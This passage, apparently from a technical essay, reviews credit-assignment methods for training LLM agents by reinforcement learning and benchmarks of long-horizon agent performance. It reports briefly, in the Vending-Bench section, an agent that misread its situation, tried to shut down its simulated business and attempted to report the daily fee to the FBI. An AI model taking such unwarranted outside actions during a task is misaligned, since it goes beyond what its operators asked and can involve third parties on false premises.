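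GRPO gets them by comparing attempts. The model tries the same task several times, and every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ receives the weight

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight attempts at the empty-basket bug pass the tests. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

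Suppose one of the failures ran for 64 turns and went wrong at turn 3, when the agent edited the wrong copy of a function. All 64 turns get −0.58. Training makes the bad edit less likely, but it applies the same penalty to the two sound commands before it and every sensible test run after it.

Much of this unfairness cancels across attempts. A command that appears in all eight attempts gets a total of $2\times1.73-6\times0.58$, which is zero. A command that appears in both successes but only two of the failures gets about +2.3. With enough attempts, training makes useful actions more likely and leaves the probability of irrelevant ones unchanged.

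The comparison needs at least one success and one failure. If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean and every weight is zero. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups contain a success, and the agent learns nothing about the task from the rest. Groups of 64 would raise that share to 47%, but each would require eight times as many attempts.

### How long the attempts are

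Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models and gives typical lengths for an attempt.

| Setting | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1 | 200–800 |
| Competition mathematics | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Household tasks and shopping (ALFWorld, WebShop) | 5–20 | 5,000–30,000 |
| Websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
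| Software repair (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Desktop computers (OSWorld) | 50–100 | 200,000–1,000,000 |

Agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens in one software-repair setup that the survey mentions. A hard math problem can take as many tokens as a shopping task, so token count alone doesn't distinguish reasoning from acting.

Zhang cautions that no universal law relates the variance of the gradient to the horizon. The variance also depends on the baseline, on which trajectories the policy produces, and on how the contributions of different actions are correlated. An earlier passage of the survey estimates that the signal for each action is about 100 times noisier with 100 turns than with one, but credit assignment does not necessarily get harder in proportion to the number of turns.

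The caution seems right because when a model is almost certain of its next command, the gradient of that command's log-probability is close to zero, so the turn adds little noise. A 100-turn attempt in which the model is unsure at only three turns may therefore be easier to learn from than a 20-turn attempt in which it is unsure at fifteen.

Li (2025) makes a similar point mathematically in *The Variance of Thought*. If the environment always responds to an action the same way, all the variation in reward comes from the model's own choices. This variation arises only where the available choices lead to different chances of success. Li calls the places where it is large "critical forks".

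Li also works out a worst case, a chain of forks where one wrong choice ruins the attempt. The agent chooses correctly half the time at the current fork and 80% of the time at each later one. With ten forks to come, only 11% of attempts that make the right choice now will succeed. It then takes about 33 attempts from this fork for the estimated benefit of the right choice to equal the noise in the estimate. With 20 forks to come, it takes about 340. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of forks because the chain allows no recovery. An agent that can reverse a bad edit has a better chance of succeeding later, so its good early choices are easier to detect.

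### What a log can't show

More attempts reduce noise, but some logs would not reveal an action's effect even with unlimited data. Zhang proves that when part of the state is hidden, a text log may not be enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

For example, suppose a programmer repairs many servers, half of which run the new version of the shop's rounding library. The programmer knows which version each server runs, but that information isn't in the logs. The programmer adds a patch on servers with the new version and leaves the code unchanged on the others, and every server passes its tests. Two different situations would produce exactly these logs.

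| Version on the server | What the programmer did | The other choice, world A | The other choice, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Patched, and the tests passed | No patch: tests fail | No patch: tests pass |
| Old | No patch, and the tests passed | Patch: tests pass | Patch: tests fail |

Patching every server instead of none would raise the success rate from 50% to 100% in world A, but lower it from 100% to 50% in world B. The two worlds differ only in outcomes that nobody saw, so no calculation on the logs can distinguish them.

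Restoring the environment reveals those outcomes. A developer can save two copies of each server before the decision, patch one, leave the other alone, and finish the task on both in the same way. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the patch's effect. That effect still depends on how the agent continues afterwards and on which tests it faces. The developer also has to restore the server itself, because feeding the old text back to the model restores only what the agent had read.

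This result applies only when a hidden fact influenced the action and is missing from the log, as in the box game. If an agent chooses its own commands and the log contains everything it saw, a hidden fact can influence the choice only through the log. Averages over many attempts are then sound evidence, which is why the policy gradient works even when the agent can't see the state. Recordings of people and logs shortened by a scaffold don't meet the condition of a complete log. In practice, two 64-turn attempts also seldom share the same history for more than a few turns, so there is little to average over.

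Training on outcomes can also penalise sound decisions. In the tiger problem, an agent that listens until it has heard two more growls from one door than from the other still opens the tiger's door 3% of the time. When that happens, GRPO would penalise the listening as well as the choice of door. Zhang examined 42 of the credit-assignment methods in detail, and only 10 explicitly addressed partial observability.

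### Hindsight and step-level credit

Most remedies try to give some turns more credit than others without the extra work of restoring the environment. GiGPO, a 2025 method that several later ones build on, finds different attempts at the same task that happen to reach the same observation and compares what followed. If two attempts both reach a certain product page and only the one that checks the size succeeds, the check gets credit. This only approximates restoring the environment, because two attempts can see the same page while the hidden state differs.

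HCAPO, which Tan and colleagues introduced in March 2026, uses hindsight instead. It adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and has the model score each action the agent took by how probable the action looks once the outcome is known. Dividing this score by the average score in the attempt gives a ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, limited to a fixed range. The method then adds a second term to GRPO's advantage:

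$$A_{i,t}=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}+\omega\,\frac{\rho_{i,t}G_{i,t}-\mu_H}{\sigma_H}.$$

Here $G_{i,t}$ is the discounted final reward, $\mu_H$ and $\sigma_H$ are the group's mean and standard deviation of $\rho_{i,t}G_{i,t}$, and $\omega$ sets the weight of the new term. This step takes only about 8% of the training time because the model scores existing text instead of generating new text.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, HCAPO completed 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. Its agents needed about 5.8 steps on WebShop instead of 7.8. However, Tan and colleagues followed the GiGPO paper's settings and reused its GRPO results instead of rerunning GRPO. GiGPO scored 90.8% and 72.8% in the same paper, which is level with HCAPO given the margins of error. Assigning credit to individual steps may therefore matter more than the source of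 that credit.

The formula also can't single out turn 3 in the failed attempt, because a reward of 0 makes $\rho_{i,t}G_{i,t}$ equal 0 for every action, whatever the ratio. HCAPO can still distinguish the steps of a successful attempt. Zhang adds that knowing the outcome alone doesn't separate luck from a real contribution, so a model's hindsight needs to be checked against restored environments.

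*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* is easier to interpret because it varies one part of a single setup. This September 2026 paper combines an episode advantage $A^E$, much like GRPO's, with a step advantage $A^S$ of GiGPO's kind:

$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A_t^{E}+\lambda_tA_t^{S}.$$

The method, called GACA, sets $\lambda_t$ by how improbable the agent's response was under its own policy, compared with the other responses in the attempt. An average response gets a $\lambda_t$ of 0.75, and one twice as surprising gets 1. The reasoning is that a model tends to be less certain where it faces a real choice, and detailed credit is more useful there. The table gives the results on ALFWorld for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

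| How the method assigns credit | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Episode credit only | 85.94% |
| Step credit only | 84.60% |
| Best fixed mixture (half of each) | 93.05% |
| GACA's adaptive mixture | 96.88% |
| GACA with surprise scores shuffled within each attempt | 88.54% |

Combining the two kinds of credit in a fixed proportion accounts for most of the improvement. The last row suggests that the adaptive weights help only when they go to the right steps, since shuffling them did worse than using no adaptation. This control is valuable on ALFWorld because even random rewards can raise scores there. But GACA's reported margin of error comes from testing one trained model repeatedly, so a second training run might change its 3.8-point lead over the best fixed mixture.

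The first row also shows how unreliable comparisons between papers can be. Episode credit alone is nearly the same method as GRPO, but the GiGPO paper reported 72.8% for GRPO with the same model and benchmark. Differences in setup can apparently change a score by 13 points, almost as much as HCAPO's gain over its borrowed GRPO result.

### Learning to predict success

Another way to find the bad turn is to train a critic, a network that predicts from the history so far how much reward is still to come. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO, normally uses one. With $V(h_t)$ for the critic's prediction, the simplest estimate of an action's advantage is

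$$r_t+\gamma V(h_{t+1})-V(h_t).$$

With a perfect critic, this would solve the turn-3 problem. The prediction would fall when the agent edited the wrong function and stay low afterwards, so turn 3 would get nearly all the blame. A critic can also learn each prediction from the next one, without needing complete successes. According to Li, this avoids the exponential number of attempts that the chain of forks would otherwise require, if the critic can distinguish between very small chances of success.

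Real critics are much less reliable. In October 2026, Liu, Kai and colleagues tested PPO's critic on ALFWorld and WebShop in *From Outcomes to Steps*. From the same point in an episode, they tried several actions, ran the episode to its end several times after each, and compared the critic's ranking of the actions with the rewards. The critic's rankings were less accurate for actions further from the end of the episode, where delayed consequences make a critic most necessary. For the most distant actions, the rankings were little better than chance.

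Their method, SCALE, gives the critic a second output, the probability that the task will eventually succeed. An action gets credit for the change in this probability, plus a declining share of later changes. If an edit lowers the predicted chance from 60% to 20%, its immediate credit is −0.4. SCALE also measures how much better the predictions are than guessing the average success rate, and gives the new credit little weight when the predictions are poor.

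The clearest evidence comes from experiments that removed parts of SCALE. Liu, Kai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on BFCL-v4, a test of calling functions, and AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps. The full method averaged 51.75% on BFCL-v4 and 49.12% on AppWorld. Removing the success prediction lowered these scores to 43.25% and 39.91%. Keeping the prediction but not checking its reliability gave 48.00% and 45.83%.

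Ordinary PPO scored 36.25% and 26.68%, but comparing SCALE with PPO probably overstates the benefit of predicting success. Judging by the method's description, SCALE without the success prediction should be very similar to PPO, yet it scored 7 and 13 points higher. Something else in the setup must account for that part of the gain.

### Collapse into repetition

Better credit assignment doesn't guarantee stable training, since an agent that learns from its own attempts can also reinforce its own bad habits. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on three small games: Bandit, a single choice between slot machines; Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; and Frozen Lake, which requires crossing a slippery grid. On Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved at first and then collapsed, under both PPO and GRPO. Early in training, the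 Bandit agent reasoned in various ways about what the machines' names might mean and which would pay more. Later it repeated the same phrases and made the same choice, a pattern the paper calls the Echo Trap. A model with 3 billion parameters didn't collapse on WebShop, perhaps because it already did fairly well before training.

When PPO trained the agent on Frozen Lake, the spread of rewards within groups shrank sharply around update 40, an early warning of the collapse in average reward around update 90. Training only on the tasks with the most varied results helped PPO more than GRPO. With PPO, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed the collapse from about update 100 to 140, and keeping the top half prevented it for the whole run.

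Zhang attributes this collapse to noisy credit over long episodes, but the games had at most five turns, and Bandit had only one. Long episodes may make the collapse worse, but it can happen without them.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. Besides the reward, the training objective usually contains two regularisation terms, one that discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour and one that encourages randomness. When all the rewards in a group are equal, the advantages are zero but the regularisation terms still act. So the model learns nothing about the task from a group of eight failures, but the update still changes it. These changes don't depend on which task the model faced, and over many updates they can erase the differences between its responses to different tasks.

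The result can be hard to notice because the model's reasoning may still vary between attempts while having little to do with the situation. Wang, Gui and colleagues detect this by checking which task in a batch makes a given piece of reasoning most probable. In a batch of 64, reasoning that ignores the task would be matched to the correct one only 1.6% of the time. Across training runs, a measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while measures of randomness had slightly negative correlations.

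The remedy is again to filter out tasks whose attempts all get similar rewards. With Qwen2.5-3B and PPO, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on Frozen Lake. With GRPO, it raised Sokoban from 12.1% to 21.1% but lowered Frozen Lake from 70.9% to 67.9%. The filter's advantage disappeared when the lake was so slippery that 80% or more of the moves were random, because the differences in reward then came mostly from luck.

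### Tasks the agent never solves

Filtering concentrates training on tasks that the agent sometimes solves, so it can't help with tasks the agent always fails. Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) measured this limit on a set of programming problems in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*. Their starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts per problem. The best of the standard reinforcement learning methods they tried raised its single-attempt success rate to 64%. The trained model no longer needed thousands of attempts, but its success rate was still below the 69% that the starting model reached with them.

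Making the model's actions more random is a poor way to get past this limit. Szot and colleagues give the example of a phone agent that just taps different points on the same button. In their method, the model first writes a short strategy with a lot of randomness, then chooses its actions with less. After a failure, they sometimes show the model the failed strategy and prompt it for one that avoids the flaws. The single-attempt success rate on the same problems reached 73%, so the trained model must have solved some problems, at least 4% of the total, that the starting model never solved in 2,048 tries.

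Recorded actions can also lead the agent to its first success. The method in *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) begins with a group of ordinary attempts at a task. If they all fail, it adds the first few recorded actions for that task to the prompt as a suggested plan and searches for the shortest plan that leads to a success. The agent then learns to make the successful attempt more likely without the plan, because it won't have one in use. The recordings don't need to include the reasoning behind the actions.

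Ji and colleagues tested this on questions that require searching the web, using Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The comparison is with GRPO on the same training tasks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rewards only | Rewards and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15.5% | 25.2% | 35.9% |
| WebWalkerQA | 3.8% | 12.1% | 39.9% |
| XBench | 14.0% | 18.0% | 37.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 8.0% | 15.3% | 20.4% |

The table shows that recordings can be useful even when the agent doesn't copy them step by step. The guided agent had information that the other lacked, so the comparison isn't evidence of a better use of the same data. The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, which rose from 36.9% to 41.7% on GAIA, presumably because a stronger model is less likely to fail every attempt at a task.

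When Ji and colleagues gave the plan without waiting for a whole group to fail, accuracy fell to 24.3% on GAIA and 19.0% on XBench, about the same as with rewards alone. A plan makes the agent write text it would rarely write by itself, and learning from such text is less stable. Inserting 10% irrelevant actions into the recordings did little harm, but inserting 20% reduced accuracy on GAIA to 29.1%.

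### The cost of fresh attempts

The policy gradient is an average over attempts by the current model, so every update makes the existing attempts slightly out of date. PPO and GRPO can reuse recent attempts by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and limiting the ratio's effect. This correction becomes unreliable as the model changes, and the agent then has to make new attempts.

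Even a small experiment needs many attempts. GACA's training run on ALFWorld, a text simulation, used 16 tasks with eight attempts each for every update, or 38,400 attempts over 300 updates. Each update took about 372 seconds, so training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took 31 hours. If each attempt took an hour because it had to be checked with a company's test suite, 300 updates would take twelve and a half days, even with all 128 attempts per update running at once.

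Methods that restore the environment and try other actions need even more sampling, since they run several new continuations for each turn they examine. The survey by Zhang describes AgentPRM, which avoids these reruns by using a critic that learns each step's value from the next step's. Its reported sample efficiency was eight times better than that of estimating the values from reruns. But relying on a critic introduces errors, which Liu, Kai and colleagues found to be largest for early actions.

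Apart from time, another obstacle is that an agent's actions can have lasting effects. In Sokoban, the agent can't pull a box back out of a corner, but the mistake ruins only one game because the next one starts afresh. An agent that practises on a real shop can send customers the wrong invoices, and no reset will undo that. It also can't make eight comparable attempts at the same task if the first one changes the shop for the other seven. Ji and colleagues chose web search partly because it is stateless, meaning that one attempt doesn't affect the next. For most other work, developers have to use a resettable copy of the environment, such as a container.

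## Measurements on long and unfamiliar tasks

Most tests of AI agents count the tasks a model finishes with whatever training and scaffold it has. The counts show that agents have improved a lot since early 2025, but they give much less evidence of why, because the tests don't isolate a cause.

### Measuring a task by human time

METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt most of the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. Each agent attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from task length. The agent's time horizon is the length at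 which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours, since agents usually finish several times faster than people do, partly because they take fewer actions. METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already been tried. The agent's own actions thus affect which problems it faces next.

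In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Growth from 59 minutes to 27 hours would give a doubling time of a little over four months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Either rate is much faster than the doubling every seven months that METR (2026) describes for 2019 to 2025.

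Estimates of individual models' time horizons are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR's early 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. There were few very long tasks, and the January 2026 set had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long ones. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, including uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

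Increasing the horizon by the same factor doesn't always mean the same amount of progress either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises with length for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty hardly rises or rises steeply with length among tasks that take people several days.

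METR's tasks also leave out some of the difficulties of acting. They are self-contained and clearly specified, so the agent rarely needs a fact that only an experienced employee would know. A failed attempt does no lasting damage because the next one starts afresh. The time horizon therefore mostly reflects how well agents handle long chains of dependent steps, and much less how well they handle missing information or irreversible mistakes.

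### Does success fall at a constant rate?

If an agent can do an eight-hour task, it isn't obvious why it should fail at a sixteen-hour one, which might be just one eight-hour task after another. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance. With $T_{50}$ for the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

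$$S(t)=2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

so doubling the length squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the horizon formula again, with minutes of human work in place of steps.

Under the model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times its 50% horizon. In METR's first data, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), and the difference is within the noise. Ord found that the exponential curve, which has one free parameter, fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, which has two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

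Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a slightly more general curve,

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/T_{50})^{k}}.$$

The failure rate is constant if $k=1$ and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be below 1 for every model, with values clustered around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply.

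| Length of task, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant failure rate ($k=1$) | Typical AI agent ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

Agents do better than the constant-rate model predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on tasks much shorter than it. The shortfall on short tasks matters for anyone who needs reliability. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, a constant failure rate implies 99% success on tasks of about 52 seconds, while $k=0.6$ implies 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds. METR's type of curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long, so the data barely constrain the 99% horizon.

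A falling failure rate can arise from mixing easy tasks with hard ones, as Ord pointed out in 2025, so it does not by itself show that agents recover from mistakes or settle into a task. Suppose an agent has a constant half-life of 30 minutes on half the tasks and 4 hours on the other half. It completes 55% of all one-hour tasks and 25% of all four-hour tasks, whereas a constant failure rate based on the one-hour result would predict 9% for the four-hour tasks. The overall failure rate falls, even though the rate within each task is constant, because almost all the longer tasks the agent completes are of the easier kind. The same caution applies to the human curve, which also pools people of different ability.

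Repeated attempts provide better evidence about what goes wrong. If failures were independent slips, an agent would succeed half the time on a task right at its horizon, and six attempts would all have the same result only 3% of the time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole dataset. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, every attempt had the same result, compared with about 60% if attempts had been independent.

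So whether an agent fails depends more on which task it is given than on chance during the attempt. A longer task may be harder mainly because it is more likely to include a step the agent can't do at all, rather than because it offers more chances for a random slip. These results don't rule out accumulating errors, since a task might cause the agent to make the same wrong edit on every attempt and never recover. But a success curve alone can't distinguish an agent that slips at random from one that lacks a particular skill.

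### Rules that have to be discovered

METR's agents know their goal from the start. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The agent sees a coloured grid and can choose from a few actions, but it has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning. An agent that finishes a level with many more actions than a person needs gets little credit. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every game, and frontier models scored under 1%.

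The older ARC-AGI-2 also uses coloured grids and unfamiliar rules but requires no interaction. The solver gets all the evidence at the start, in a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation. It must then infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark in May 2025.

| Date | ARC-AGI-2 (all evidence given) | ARC-AGI-3 (evidence gathered by acting) |
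|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 3% (o3) | Not yet released |
| February–March 2026 | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Under 1% (all frontier models) |
| November 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup) |

In early 2026, models that could usually infer a rule from examples could do almost nothing when they had to produce the examples themselves. This is what one would expect if gathering information were a separate skill, as the tiger problem suggests. But the gap doesn't measure exploration alone, because a game takes many more steps than a puzzle and the efficiency rule can turn a slow success into a score near zero.

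GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, also became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's verification, according to which this run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model was the same in both runs, so the setup accounts for the 30-point difference, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most in this area. The adapted software may supply something the model lacks, such as a good record of earlier moves, in which case the skill belongs partly to the scaffold. Or the standard software may prevent the model from using an ability it already has, for instance by discarding reasoning that it was trained to rely on, in which case the standard score understates what the model can do.

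The setup can change which model scores higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, while Astra scored 70.3% on that setup and 100% on the adapted one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists separating the model's contribution from that of the software around it, the scaffold, as one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems. It also reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better scaffold.

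### A shop that must keep going

Agents can also fail at long tasks in which no single action is hard. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine and 500 dollars, and charges it 2 dollars a day. The agent orders stock by email, sets prices, refills the machine and collects the money over months of simulated time. A run can take more than 20 million tokens.

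Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the original test, ended with an average net worth of about 2,200 dollars over five runs, while a person who tried the task once reached about 840 dollars. But in its worst run, the model sold nothing and finished with less than it started with. The average does not show this variation, which matters to anyone who has to rely on one run.

The agent saw only the most recent part of its history and had to keep notes on the rest, but Backlund and Petersson found no clear relationship between when an agent's context filled up and when its business broke down. Breakdowns often began when the agent slightly misread the state. It would assume that an order had arrived when it was still on its way, try to stock the machine, fail, and draw increasingly strange conclusions from the failure. In one run, the agent decided to close the business, found that the daily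 fee continued, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

A person would have waited a day for the delivery. The mistake was recoverable, but the agent's response to it ruined the run. Self-conditioning may have contributed, since the context filled with the agent's own confused messages, but the experiment didn't test this. A longer context wouldn't by itself have corrected the agent's false idea about the delivery, so Chen and colleagues' distinction between long tasks, long contexts and long-term memory is useful here. The models tested date from early 2025, so the results illustrate this kind of failure but don't show how often it happens with current agents.

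### Paid work

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had already paid for, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators judge whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

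This is a large gain on tasks that nobody designed for automatic scoring. It is hard to say how much of it comes from acting better in a loop, because the index records the same verdict whatever caused a failure. An agent can fail a project because it never opened its own video to check it, but also because it has poor visual taste or can't handle a file format.

Other measurements of real work from the same month look less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal research tasks with the horizons predicted for the same models from METR's trend. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's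 internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may arise because the predictions were extrapolated from a general index of capabilities. The rest is plausibly due to the tasks themselves, since METR describes its own as suited to a newcomer with no background knowledge, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and half-documented code that the agent may never see.

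METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new evaluations for METR's researchers. The researchers found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

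### Two explanations of the same gains

One explanation of this progress is that acting in a closed loop is a separate skill, which models are now gaining because developers train them as agents. In 2025 METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than knowing how to do single steps. The gap between the two ARC tests in early 2026 fits this explanation, as does the timing of the progress. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's January 2026 update, horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since then, as developers put more computing power into reinforcement learning. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizable share of developers' computing power. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold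 growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't begun by November 2026.

The other explanation is that models did better on long tasks because they improved at nearly everything. Under Ord's constant-rate model, a horizon 27 times as long requires only a failure rate 27 times lower. An AI model could achieve that by knowing more about programming, without getting better at recovering from mistakes or exploring. Sudden rises from near zero also happen on tests that involve no acting, such as ARC-AGI-2, where scores went from 3% to 77% in nine months.

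The speed-up since 2024 doesn't distinguish between them, because developers used reinforcement learning on mathematics as well as on agent tasks. A model that learns to check its work on long proofs may also check its work when debugging. The weaker results on judgment tasks suggest another dividing line, which is whether software can score the result automatically. Designing an evaluation and repairing a program can both take many steps in a closed loop, but only the repair can be scored this way, and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply when scoring is automatic. Perhaps agent training has so far overcome the difficulty of long tasks only when their answers can be checked.

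I would not expect more scores of this kind to settle the matter.

 

Between March 2025 and November 2026, the models, their training and their scaffolds all changed, usually in the same release. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2 therefore differ in pretraining, reinforcement learning and software, and comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. The two Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 are an exception, but they isolate only the effect of the setup.

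A developer could separate the two explanations by training one copy of a pretrained model on long reasoning problems and another on agent tasks, using equal computing power. Both copies would then run in the same scaffold on two versions of the same puzzles, one that supplies all the evidence and one where the agent has to find it. If closed-loop skill is separate from general ability, the first copy should improve mainly on the version that supplies the evidence, while the second should improve on both. If general ability explains most of the gain, the two copies should improve by similar amounts on each version.
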